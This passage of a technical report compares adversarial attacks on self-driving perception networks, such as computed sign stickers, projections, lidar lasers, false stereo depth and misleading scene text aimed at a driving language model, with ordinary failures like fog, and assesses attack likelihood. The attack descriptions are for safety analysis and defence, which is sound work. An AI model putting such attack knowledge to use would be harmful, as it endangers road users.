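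Adversarial training raised accuracy on noisy and blurred images, as Ford and colleagues would expect, but lowered it in fog from 90% to 73%. Part of that loss is not specific to fog, because the same network's accuracy also fell nine points on clean images. Training with random noise gives clearer evidence of a loss specific to fog and low contrast, because it lowered accuracy by only about three points on clean images but by 18 points in fog and 25 in low contrast.

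Whether adversarial training helped depends on how one averages the results. Average accuracy across all the disturbances rose from 77% to 81%. But if one divides the adversarially trained network's error rate for each disturbance by the ordinary network's and averages the ratios, the adversarially trained network is 8% worse. It made 2.7 times as many errors in fog, where the ordinary network made few. A single robustness score can hide such a loss, even though drivers meet fog more often than random pixel noise.

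Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by treating an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves vary gradually across the picture, like a sky that brightens towards the horizon, and high-frequency waves vary from pixel to pixel. Random noise has a larger share of its strength at high frequencies than ordinary photographs do, while fog and low contrast mainly change the low frequencies. Training on noisy or attacked images teaches the network to ignore fine patterns and rely on the coarse ones that fog alters.

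This explanation has a limit, because its own proponents found that matching frequencies was not enough. They trained a network on random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as fog, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 46% in the thickest fog and from 96% to 91% in the lightest. The noise lacked the structure of real fog, which hides distant things more than near ones and brightens the scene in a regular way.

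Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies to which a network is sensitive depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. An engineer therefore cannot assume from results on other networks that adversarial training will make a road detector less accurate in fog, and would have to test the detector before and after training.

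Another reason to be careful with these figures is that CIFAR-10 images are tiny, show one object each, and have software-generated fog. A driving network has to find many objects in a large image, some of them small and far away. Abrecht and colleagues nevertheless apply the warning to driving, saying that adversarial training can reduce robustness to some disturbances. They want developers to look for such side effects and to justify their training decisions with evidence.

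In driving, performance differs most clearly between attacks and good conditions. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) reports that the gap between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack is still huge on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. Good performance on ordinary streets evidently does not make a network resistant to attacks. The gap does not show how either kind of accuracy relates to performance in fog.

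### What an attacker can do that weather cannot

Even when an attack and an ordinary disturbance exploit the same weakness, they reach it in different ways. In the earlier example of a flat boundary and a 224 × 224 image, an attacker who knows the direction to the boundary needs a change of length 2.33σ. A random change of twice that length would cause an error only if it pointed within 60 degrees of that direction, and in 150,528 dimensions the probability of that is less than one in 10⁸⁰⁰⁰. No fleet will drive long enough to meet such a disturbance by chance. Ordinary noise causes errors only because it is much larger than this.

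The calculation assumes that every direction of change to an image is equally likely. Rain, shadows and dirt change images in more regular ways, so they could cause errors more often than the calculation implies. It also covers only faint changes spread over the whole image. Accidental and deliberate changes differ less when the change is a sticker, which alters a small area by a large amount, because ordinary stickers and graffiti already appear on road signs.

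Suppose one sticker design in a thousand fools a network. A test with randomly chosen designs gives an error rate of 0.1%, which may look tolerable. An attacker who can try 1,000 designs on a copy of the network has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and with 3,000 designs the chance is 95%. The attacker can then print only the successful design and put it on any number of signs, so the average error rate doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed.

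Some attacks let the attacker choose when a perception network fails. A missed stop sign is most dangerous when another car is crossing. Suppose this happens on one approach in 20, and the driver is looking away on one approach in ten. A random miss coincides with both about once in 200. Someone who watches the junction and switches on a projector only when another car is crossing raises that to one in ten. A sticker gives the attacker less control because it stays in place and affects every passing car, but the attacker can still choose a dangerous junction.

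**Adapting to the defence.** An attacker may change methods after a manufacturer retrains its network, unlike a natural cause of failure such as fog. Serban and colleagues report that nine defences presented at a leading machine learning conference in 2018 were all later broken. Seven of them only made it harder to compute which pixel changes would increase the error, and researchers defeated these with an attack that worked around the obstacle. Other researchers broke the remaining two. Defences with a mathematical proof also have limits, because the proof covers only changes up to a certain size, and an attacker can use a different kind of change.

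A set of foggy images remains a useful test after engineers retrain the network, at least until the cameras or the roads change. Attacked images may stop being useful because they were computed to exploit the old network. The new network may pass the test because its weaknesses have changed, so the engineers have to compute new attacks against it.

A perception network's error rate on a test set is a reasonable starting point for estimating the risk from ordinary failures, especially when field records show how often each triggering condition occurs, but it does not measure the risk from attacks.

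Random failures and deliberate attacks are not entirely distinct, however. A fleet that drives hundreds of millions of kilometres in effect searches for failures too, because it meets combinations of conditions that no test team thought of. An unfamiliar sign design can also cause the same error in every car that passes it, much as an attacker's sticker would. But an attacker searches more efficiently and has reason to keep the weakness secret, whereas fleet experience helps the manufacturer fix it.

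### Robustness, safety and security

Serban and colleagues argue that robustness to small changes is not the same as safety or security, though researchers often treat it that way. They describe safety as a property of the whole system, so a network's error on an altered sign need not be dangerous if the car checks the result against a map. Some of the changes studied may also never occur where the system operates. They suggest that tests with common disturbances can be more relevant to safety.

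Doubts about the security threat focus on the attacker's other options. In the best-known stop-sign experiments, people could see the alterations, and covering or removing the sign would have been simpler. An attacker who only wants a car to miss a sign has no reason to keep the change small.

That objection is fair for crude attacks, but not for all attacks. If somebody removes a stop sign, human drivers are affected too, and the road authority will probably replace it. A sticker that people regard as harmless could stay up for months and affect only cars that rely on the vulnerable network. A small change is therefore useful to an attacker who wants to go unnoticed or to target only automated vehicles.

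Yan and Yin acknowledge that adversarial examples are usually considered a cybersecurity topic, but they link them to three SOTIF challenges. The first is rare scenarios, because malicious signs and obstacles can be part of a car's operating environment. The second is the complexity of driving systems, since large networks tend to be more robust but cars need small ones. The third is uncertainty, because a network's confidence in its output may be related to its robustness, though they say studies of this link had not been extended to driving.

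The link to rare scenarios is the weakest of the three. Engineers can at least try to estimate from data how often rare events such as an overturned lorry occur. But the frequency of malicious signs depends on what people decide to do, and it could change within weeks if someone published instructions.

Yan and Yin's more practical proposal is to use universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that each fool a network on many different images, as SOTIF test cases. They suggest that these patterns can simulate bad weather and sensor failures. This is plausible for some sensor faults, because a damaged sensor can also add a fixed pattern to every frame. Before using a pattern to simulate rain, a team would have to show that the pattern and real rain make the network miss the same objects. Even the artificial noise that Yin and colleagues matched to fog, a much closer imitation than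 a pattern computed to cause errors, made networks worse in fog when they were trained on it.

ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats only as a source of hazards, so a SOTIF team can still use adversarial search as a test method, just as a bridge engineer can load a scale model until it breaks without expecting sabotage.

According to Abrecht and colleagues, ISO 21448 distinguishes between known and unknown scenarios. It requires developers to show that the remaining risk from the unknown ones is acceptable, and to monitor vehicles in the field for new risks. An adversarial search can help by revealing a weakness before any car meets it on the road. The SOTIF team then has to determine whether anything in the operational design domain, such as mud on a sign, could trigger the same weakness. If so, the weakness needs a SOTIF remedy, but if only a carefully computed pattern can trigger it,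 the finding goes to the people who assess attacks under ISO/SAE 21434.

On this reading, two stickers on the same stop sign can belong to different analyses. A football club's sticker is not an attack, and such stickers are a foreseeable part of city streets, so the SOTIF team should test for them. A sticker designed to defeat the network is a security threat, even if it looks much the same.

### Sorting a given failure

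An engineer who finds a failure, whether adversarial or ordinary, can compare it with the most similar failure of the other kind by asking whether the two share a weakness, a trigger and a remedy. Each needs its own check because two failures can share one but not the others.

When a patterned sticker makes the network miss a stop sign, an engineer can test whether the cause is an ordinary weakness by replacing the sticker with plain ones of the same size, colour and position. If the network still misses the sign, it has trouble with partly covered signs in general. If only the original pattern causes the miss, the network is sensitive to that pattern, and the next step is to find out whether dirt, shadows or damaged paint produce similar patterns.

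An adversarial failure has the same trigger as an ordinary one if the input could occur in the operational design domain without anyone trying to fool the car. Grain in a night image or a sign hidden by snow could occur this way, but a faint computed pattern across the whole image is too improbable to arise by chance, as explained above. If the trigger is the same, the engineer can estimate exposure from driving data.

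To find out whether the same remedy works for both kinds of failure, engineers have to test each fix against the other kind. After fixing an ordinary failure, they run a new search for attacks that fool the updated network, and after adding a defence against attacks, they repeat the tests in fog, rain and low light.

| Deliberate failure | Ordinary counterpart | Same weakness? | Same trigger? | Same remedy? |
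|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone paints over a stop sign | Snow covers the sign | Yes, the information is missing | Yes, in effect | Yes, for example a map |
| Faint computed pattern over the image | Camera grain at night | Largely | No | Partly, as training with noise helps somewhat against attacks |
| Faint computed pattern over the image | Fog | Doubtful | No | No, and the remedies can conflict |
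| Patterned sticker on a sign | Ordinary sticker on a sign | Replace the pattern to find out | No, unless plain stickers also work | Only if the weakness is the same |
| A mark activates a backdoor | The same mark on a network without the backdoor | No | The mark may occur by chance | No, someone has to find and remove the backdoor |

An adversarial failure and an ordinary perception failure can share one entry in the safety analysis if they have the same underlying weakness, likelihood and fix. If only the weakness is the same, the perception team can investigate it once but needs two estimates of likelihood and perhaps two fixes. Training on more pictures of rain, signs or stickers is least likely to help with a backdoor, because ordinary training data did not cause it.

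## Whether a fooled network changes what the car does

A car may still stop at a stop sign that its perception network missed in dozens of camera frames, and it may brake for a non-existent obstacle that the network reported for half a second. Tracking, sensor fusion, maps, sign memory and planning lie between the network's output and the brakes, and each can suppress an error or pass it on. An engineer weighing attacks against ordinary failures therefore has to compare what the car does in each case, because the network's error rate can be a poor guide to the car's behavior.

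### From a missed frame to the stop line

A car approaching a stop sign at 35 mph (56 km/h) needs about 20 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so it has to detect the sign before it gets that close.

The tracker keeps the car's list of detected objects. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compares several trackers' settings. The tracker in Apollo, Baidu's driving software, adds an object after four detections in a row and removes it after six misses in a row, so a single missed frame doesn't take an object off the list. Another tracker removes an object only after 40 misses. At 20 frames a second, that takes two seconds, during which the car covers 31 metres. If the network last detected a sign 50 metres away, the sign is still on the list when the car has to brake.

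Requiring four detections in a row keeps brief false detections off the list, but it may also keep out a real sign that the network detects only in every other frame.

With sensor fusion, a lidar can reveal a pedestrian whom the camera network has missed, but it helps much less with signs, whose meaning depends on lettering and colour. The benefit also depends on how the car combines the sensors. If it brakes only when camera and lidar both detect a pedestrian, an attacker can hide the pedestrian by fooling either one. If one detection is enough, the attacker has to fool both to hide someone, but can cause needless braking by fooling one.

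A car with an up-to-date map can stop at a junction even if its camera misses the sign. The map does not help with a temporary sign at roadworks, and a car that ignored every sign missing from its map would also ignore new ones. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) looked at the websites and manuals of 13 car brands that offer sign recognition. For 12 of the brands, the researchers found no evidence that the function uses anything besides the camera. Manuals leave out a lot, so this is only weak evidence that those cars have no map to fall back on.

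A missed stop sign affects planning when the sign is the car's only reason to stop, but not when the car is already stopping for a queue at the junction.

### The dispute over stickered stop signs

Researchers first argued about whether a physical attack could fool a network in a moving car. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues pointed out in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that earlier experiments had used photographs taken from close up, whereas a car sees a sign from many distances and angles. They attached printed adversarial signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen of a Lincoln MKZ. YOLO, a fast and widely used object detector, rarely misread the signs in the camera's images. On one drive it reported a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the others.

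They concluded that a majority vote over recent frames would identify the sign, and that adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact". However, they tested only their own attacks, which they admitted were not ideal because much of the change affected outputs unrelated to stop signs. Their detector also found only 30% of the unaltered signs in their photographs.

The same month, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, presented stickers designed to fool a network from a range of distances and angles. They filmed a stickered stop sign from a car travelling at up to 20 mph, and their network classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in 84.8% of the sampled frames. But this network was a classifier, which gives one label to a whole image. The researchers had cropped each frame to the sign by hand, whereas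 a car needs a detector to find the sign first.

In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*) ran YOLO and another common detector, Faster R-CNN, on the Eykholt group's pictures and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues attributed the original attack's success to cropping, which presents the sign at the same size and position every time. A detector draws its own boxes inexactly, so the pattern keeps shifting within the box. They claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune.

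Three of the four doubters fooled detectors themselves two months later. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) announced the first examples that worked. The other group followed with *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). In outdoor videos, YOLO missed the stop sign in 63.5% of frames when the sign carried stickers and in 72.5% when a poster covered it. The poster also fooled Faster R-CNN in 40.2% of frames, although the group had not designed it for that detector.

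Detectors were vulnerable, but Lu and colleagues' doubt about moving cars had not been resolved. Eykholt and colleagues left moving vehicles as an open question, and their tests covered distances only up to 30 feet, or about 9 metres. A car at 25 mph needs more than 10 metres to stop even when it brakes hard, so it should already be braking when it comes within that range.

Later researchers continued to measure attacks by counting frames. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) defines an attack's success rate as the share of a video's frames in which it fools the detector. An attack that hides a sign only when the car is far away can therefore score the same as one that hides it only at close range, although the two affect the car quite differently.

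### Stop signs and pedestrians in simulation

Wang, Luo and colleagues found that none of the published attacks on stop signs had been tested on a complete driving system, so they built such a test. They printed altered stop signs, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance bands. They then ran a driving simulator that randomly deleted detections of its own stop sign to match the measured rates. The simulated car used an ordinary tracker, Apollo's planner and standard control software.

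Researchers tested five combinations of three published attacks and four detectors, running each ten times at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The simulated car never ran the stop sign, even though the attacks had an average success rate of about 45% on the detectors and the best reached 71%.

An attack that makes a detector miss a sign in some frames may not change what the car does. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop. In one attack on a version of YOLO, the detector still found the altered sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away. Apollo's tracker removes a sign only after six misses in a row. If misses are independent, the chance of missing the sign in any given six frames in a row is about one in a million.

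The 71% success rate also overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over all nine distance bands, and the detector, YOLO v2, never found even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Scored the same way, the unaltered sign counts as "hidden" 66% of the time, so the attack added about five percentage points.

However, the car's perfect record depended on how hard it braked. In further tests at 35 mph with Apollo's tracker settings, one of the original attacks never made the car run the sign when it could brake at 6 metres per second squared, but succeeded in 20% of runs when it braked at 3.4 metres per second squared. Stopping at the gentler rate takes about 36 metres, so the car has to detect the sign while it is still small in the image and easier to hide. With a tracker that drops the sign after five missed detections, the attack succeeded in 50% of runs at the gentler rate.

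Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to focus on the distances that matter for braking. The car failed to stop at the sign in about 70% of runs on average, counting only the speeds and detectors for which it always stopped at an unaltered sign. They also tested a printed T-shirt intended to hide a pedestrian. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the car passed the stop line or hit the pedestrian when using YOLO v5, the newest detector they tested.

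| Attack on YOLO v5 in simulation | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop sign, redesigned | 10 | 80 | 100 |
| Pedestrian, original | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| Pedestrian, redesigned | 70 | 80 | 90 |

These attacks are more effective against a faster car because it has to react from farther away, where they work best. A developer who tests them at walking pace in a car park may therefore underestimate the risk.

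The original T-shirt attack caused a collision in about 47% of runs across three detectors. At 15 to 20 metres, it hid the pedestrian from YOLO v5 in 37% of frames, whereas the original stop-sign attack hid the sign in only 0.3%. The driving software withstood the stop-sign attacks because they were weak at the distances where the car had to decide whether to stop, so those results don't show that it withstands attacks in general.

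The simulation may also overstate the car's safety. It deleted each detection independently, but real misses tend to come in runs because consecutive frames look alike, and a run of misses makes a tracker drop an object. In other ways the test favored the attacker, who had full knowledge of the network and faced a car with no lidar to check the camera. Wang, Luo and colleagues say the effect on real driving systems remains unclear.

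### Hidden signs and production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested three published hiding attacks on four production cars from 2023 and 2024. They name five models, from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, but do not disclose which four they tested. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both.

The researchers had no copy of the networks in these cars, so they computed each attack on two publicly available ones. Three attacks, two public networks and five pairings of a car with a sign type gave 30 combinations. They ran each combination three times on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons and at the site's 5 mph speed limit.

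Two of the 30 combinations worked, both in all three runs. In each, the attack hid the stop sign from the car that recognised both types of sign, but no attack hid a speed limit sign from that car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% on networks the attacks were not designed for. One of the three attacks had previously fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars in this test.

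Three runs are too few to show how reliably each attack works. An attack that works on 37% of approaches would succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time, and one that works on 63% would fail three times in a row equally often. The researchers doubted that a few more runs would change anything, since every combination gave the same result each time. That is reasonable for identical conditions, but the light on another day could well change the results.

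They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They tested only one model from each of four of the five brands, but this figure counts every car all five sold. Different models of one brand can have different cameras and software, so the true share could be much smaller.

An attack counted as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it. This is the right measure for a function that informs the driver, but it does not show what a car would do if it braked for stop signs by itself. The tests show that a sticker can stop a production car from displaying a sign, but they do not show that a sticker has made such a car drive through a junction.

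### What sign memory does to an attack

The researchers also found that three of the four cars store signs by location. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. The three cars still displayed the sign at the right place, and cleared a stored stop sign only after passing it. The fourth car, which recognised only stop signs, no longer had the sign in memory after 20 seconds. A tracker typically keeps an object in memory for less than three seconds.

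Memory of this kind makes sense for driving, because a speed limit applies from the sign onwards even if a lorry blocks the view of it. It also makes signs harder to hide and easier to fake. Suppose a car remembers a sign after detecting it in a single frame, and the camera captures 20 frames on the approach. An attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames has to work in all 20. If the frames are independent, the chance of that is

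0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or 12%.

An attack that fakes a sign with only 10% success per frame has to work just once, and its chance is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88, or 88%.

The hiding attack is nine times as effective as the faking attack by the usual measure, but it is much less likely to affect what the car keeps in memory.

Consecutive real frames look so alike that their errors are correlated: if the network misses the sign in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. If the 20 frames amount to four groups of five near-identical ones, hiding succeeds with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%, and faking with probability 34%. If all 20 succeed or fail together, the chances return to 90% and 10%, and memory makes no difference.

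Lighting can also correlate an attack's success across the frames of one approach. Suppose a sticker hides the sign in every frame on overcast days and in 80% of frames on sunny days, and half the days are overcast. The average is still 90% per frame, but the attack succeeds on about 51% of approaches, rather than the 12% expected if frames were independent. Almost all of those successes occur on overcast days, so an attacker who can wait for overcast weather has a higher success rate.

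Differences in the attack's success rate along a single approach have the opposite effect. An attack that always hides the sign in the far half of the approach and never in the near half succeeds 50% of the time on average, but the car always detects the sign eventually. A faked sign that is always detected in the far half and never in the near half always gets into the car's memory.

**Counting stretches of road.** Wang, Xie and colleagues build memory into a measure that does not treat every frame as a separate chance. They divide the approach into *m* stretches, each as long as the distance the car covers in the time it needs to memorise a sign. If *h*ⱼ is the share of frames in stretch *j* in which an attack hides a sign, and *a*ⱼ is the share in which an attack fakes one, then

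chance of hiding = *h*₁ × *h*₂ × … × *h*ₘ

chance of faking = 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) … (1 − *a*ₘ).

If an attack has a 50% chance of success in each of five stretches, hiding a sign works 3% of the time and faking one works 97% of the time. The formulas in effect assume that frames within a stretch succeed or fail together and that separate stretches are independent. The time needed to memorise a sign is also uncertain. One second was enough in the tests, but the researchers did not try anything shorter, so they averaged over times from 0.05 seconds to one second.

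Using this measure, they re-assessed the three hiding attacks on the networks each was designed for. The success rate fell from 57% of frames to 6.6% of approaches for the attack by Eykholt and colleagues, from 87% to 45% for the one by Zhao and colleagues, and from 48% to 5% for the third. The ranking of attacks can also reverse. Counted by frames, the hiding attack by Zhao and colleagues succeeded about three times as often as their faking attack. With memory included, faking succeeded on 88% of approaches, almost twice as often as hiding.

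An attack's effect on the car also depends on how easily a sign enters the car's memory, which the tests do not measure. Suppose the car remembers a sign only after four detections in a row, as Apollo's tracker does. Over 20 independent frames, an attack with a 90% chance of hiding a real sign in each frame keeps it out of memory 99.8% of the time, while an attack with a 10% chance of faking a sign in each frame almost never gets it remembered. If the frames instead come in groups of five near-identical ones, a single detected group is enough for the car to remember the sign, so hiding succeeds 66% of the time and faking 34%. To predict an attack's effect, an assessor therefore needs to know both the rule for remembering a sign and how strongly the network's errors are correlated from frame to frame.

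Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason why so few of the attacks on production cars worked. Their results give some reason to doubt this, because the car that forgot stop signs resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the only car fooled was one that remembers signs. A simpler explanation is that attacks computed on public networks often fail on the different networks inside these cars. Memory probably matters more when an attack works on the network at least some of the time.

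Recent results fit the idea that faked signs are the easier target. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make patterns that look like logos or graffiti to people but that a network reads as traffic signs. They report 97% success against sign recognition in production cars from two brands. On PASS, a simulation platform for driving systems, their patterns caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time, while older faking attacks never did. So memory does not make every fake sign work, and a complete driving system can still filter out the poorer ones.

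Sign memory affects ordinary errors in the same way. If spray hides a sign in most frames, a car with memory can still act on the few frames where the network detects it. But if the network once mistakes an ad for a speed limit, the car may display the wrong limit after passing the ad. A developer who adds sign memory therefore has more reason to reduce false detections, whether or not anyone attacks the car.

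### Projections, lasers, text and false depth

Other attacks have been tested in very different ways. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) describes using images that appear for a split second to deceive driver-assistance systems. Sato and colleagues (2025) attacked the lidar of a moving vehicle with false laser signals. CHAI uses misleading text in the scene to influence a driving language model, a network that interprets camera images and answers in words. *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing images from two lenses.

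| Attack | Tested on | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Split-second projections | Commercial driver-assistance systems | The system responds to an image as if it were a real object |
| False laser signals | Moving test vehicle | The attack works at 60 km/h and from 110 metres away |
| Misleading text | Driving language model, not a production car | 81.8% success |
| False stereo depth | Commercial stereo camera | Obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer |
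| False stereo depth | Driving software in a real-world test | An attack lasting half a second triggers emergency braking |
| False stereo depth | Simulation | The attack is feasible at up to 40 km/h |

The stereo result shows how a perception error can affect the car's driving even if the car detects every object. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h with an obstacle 30 metres ahead. If the obstacle appears 20 metres farther away, the planner calculates that the car will reach it in 3.6 seconds, when it will actually take 2.2. If the obstacle appears 12 metres closer, the planner uses a distance of 18 metres. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 16 metres to stop, so emergency braking would be reasonable if the obstacle really were that close.

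A tracker might reject an object that jumps 20 metres for a single frame, but half a second is 15 frames at 30 frames a second, and Apollo's tracker needs only four to accept an object. Bhupathiraju and colleagues say that existing defences did not stop the attack, and propose one that checks for inconsistent depth estimates.

Engineers fuse lidar with camera data partly because a sticker that fools a camera should not affect lidar, and that remains true of most stickers. But Sato and colleagues' laser attack means that an engineer cannot assume the lidar is right whenever the two sensors disagree. If a car brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle, an attacker would have to fool both at once to keep it from braking, which is harder than fooling one.

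The 81.8% figure for misleading text is the hardest to translate into vehicle behaviour. It measures how often the attack influenced a language model, and a tracker that links boxes from frame to frame cannot check a wrong answer in words. A developer who lets such a model make driving decisions would need another check, such as a separate planner that will not drive towards an obstacle whatever the model recommends. Until someone tests the attack on a complete vehicle with such a check, 81.8% is no better a guide to what the car would do than the 71% was for stop signs.

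## How likely an attack is beside an ordinary perception failure

There is no record of how often people try to fool perception networks on the road, so assessors judge the likelihood of an attack by considering who would want the result, what the attack costs, how much skill it takes, how easy it is to set up and hide, and whether a simpler method would work as well.

The audit method in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) starts by sorting threats into four levels according to how concrete the research on them is. The first level is theoretical work that is independent of any driving function, and the fourth is a vulnerability that someone has exploited in practice. The scale measures how far researchers have taken an attack, which is only part of how likely it is, because an attack can be ready for years without anyone wanting to use it.

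### Who would want a car to miss a sign

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) identify several products and services that people have a reason to attack with misleading inputs. Spammers craft images to get advertisements past filters, malware writers disguise their programs, and people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop or re-film the picture to evade copyright detection. Such attacks are common, and in each case somebody profits from the wrong classification.

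It is harder to see who would gain from making a car miss a stop sign. Connected Automated Driving's *Risk analysis for forecasting cyberattacks against connected and autonomous vehicles* lists six scenarios from a study published in 2021: joyriding, kidnapping, domestic abuse, manipulation of the autopilot, a large transport accident, and paralysis of the transport system. Most of them suit an attacker who has broken into the car's computers. Joyriders and kidnappers need to control where the car goes, and a sticker can't give them that control. An abuser who wants to harm one person gains little from a sticker that affects every passing car, and paralysing a city would take stickers at many junctions.

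That leaves manipulating the autopilot and perhaps causing a large accident. Pranks are also plausible, and so is insurance fraud, since someone staging a rear-end collision could use a car that brakes for a non-existent pedestrian. The number of people with such motives is a guess, and if it is ten times too high, the expected number of attacks will be ten times too high as well.

### Cost, skill and concealment

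A poster of a pedestrian costs a few dollars and takes no skill. A computed patch is just as cheap to print, but computing it takes skill. Once someone publishes the pattern, others can print it without understanding it, but they will need skill too if it fails on the car they want to fool. Such failures occurred in 28 of the 30 combinations that Wang, Xie and colleagues tried on production cars.

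Concealment matters both during an attack and afterwards. Someone putting up a sticker is visible for a minute, but the sticker may stay up for months. Someone using a projector is visible for as long as the attack lasts, but leaves nothing behind.

Much of the research on defences assumes that an attacker must keep the change too small to see. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling real case of this constraint. A subtle change can give an attacker deniability and more time before anyone notices, but an attacker who cannot make one can use an obvious change instead. Gilmer and colleagues also describe five sets of rules for what an attacker may do, which the last column of the table applies to a stop sign.

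| What the attacker may do | Example | At a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Change a given input so that nobody can tell | None found | An invisible pattern on the sign |
| Change a given input but keep its content | A cropped boxing broadcast | Visible stickers on a sign that people can still read |
| Create any input that looks genuine | A disguise that passes both a face-recognition camera and guards | A poster that passes for an advertisement |
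| Create any input with the required content | An image that carries a spam advertisement | A home-made stop sign |
| Create any input at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone | A bag over the sign |

A roadside attacker can choose any of these rows, so a test limited to the first row leaves out most of the attacker's options, including all the easy ones.

### Knocking the sign over

According to Gilmer and colleagues, an attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction can cover the stop sign with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it or knock it over. Knocking it over works against every network, in any light and from any angle, and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs whether or not there is an attack.

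Attackers who want a car to brake unnecessarily also have simple methods, such as putting up a real stop sign where none belongs or leaving a large cardboard box in the lane.

Attackers can also hide a sign or knock it down, so they are less likely to use computed stickers unless they want to go unnoticed or affect only automated cars. Deliberate attacks on signs are no less likely overall, but more of them are likely to be ones that a more robust network cannot resist, because an image of a fallen sign contains nothing to recognise. A map or cautious behaviour at unmarked junctions is more useful against those attacks.

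### The Irvine scores

Chakraborty and Chen (2024), in *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, turned some of these factors into numbers. They surveyed 56 papers from 2017 to 2023 on physical attacks against perception and found eight types of attack. They define risk as the likelihood that someone will use a type of attack in real life, leaving aside how much harm it would do.

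They name seven factors: the attacker's knowledge of the system, the attack's effectiveness, its robustness to weather and light, how easily someone can deploy it, how well it stays hidden, what it costs, and whether researchers tested it on a component, in simulation or on a whole vehicle. For an attack *A* and factors *R*₁ to *R*ₙ, the score is

Risk(*A*) = P(*A* | *R*₁, …, *R*ₙ) = P(*A* | *R*₁) × … × P(*A* | *R*ₙ),

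where P(*A* | *R*₁) is the likelihood that an attacker uses *A*, judged from the first factor alone.

Chakraborty and Chen's first ranking uses only deployment, concealment and cost. They score each factor 1, 2/3 or 1/3, where 1 is best for the attacker, so a low-cost attack scores 1 for cost. They call the values subjective and say that finding the real ones would take a user study.

| Type of attack | Deployment | Concealment | Cost | Score |
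|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image of a road object | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch on an object | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Camouflage over a whole object | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Specially shaped 3D object | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
| Light projection | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Laser or infrared light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Sound aimed at the camera | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

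The printed image ranks first because anyone can place one and it can pass for a roadside advertisement. It needs no computed pattern and works if the network mistakes a flat picture of a person for a real one. A patch scores slightly lower because its noise-like pattern looks odd.

Laser attacks rank as the least likely, despite high success rates in experiments. One such attack used a function generator, an oscilloscope, an amplifier, a photodiode, a laser diode, lenses, a camera tracking system and a motorised mount. This equipment costs about $10,000, is hard to carry and is visible from the street, so few people would use it to make a stranger's car brake.

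The first two places in the ranking do not depend on the numbers chosen, because a printed image is best on all three factors and a patch is one step below the best on only one. But if "medium" counted as 1/2 instead of 2/3, camouflage would score 0.25 and lose third place to 3D objects, at 0.33.

The scores are not probabilities, however. Chakraborty and Chen multiply the factors on the grounds that each affects the attacker's choice independently, but multiplying is not the right way to combine such likelihoods. If two factors are independent, both in general and among the attackers who use *A*, then

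P(*A* | *R*₁, *R*₂) = P(*A* | *R*₁) × P(*A* | *R*₂) / P(*A*),

where P(*A*) is the share of all attackers who use *A*. Suppose that 5% of attackers use patches, and that each of two factors on its own would raise this to 10%. Together they raise it to 20%, whereas plain multiplication gives 1%, less than the original share. The scores are best read as an index of convenience.

The ranking also leaves out effectiveness, so an attack that is easy to deploy but rarely works can come first. The seven factors do not include motive, and the comparison does not include simple alternatives such as knocking over a stop sign. On the same scale, that would get 1 for deployment, 1 for cost, and perhaps 1/3 or 2/3 for concealment. The resulting score of 0.33 or 0.67 would put it level with a 3D object or a patch.

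### Likelihood from unrealistic tests

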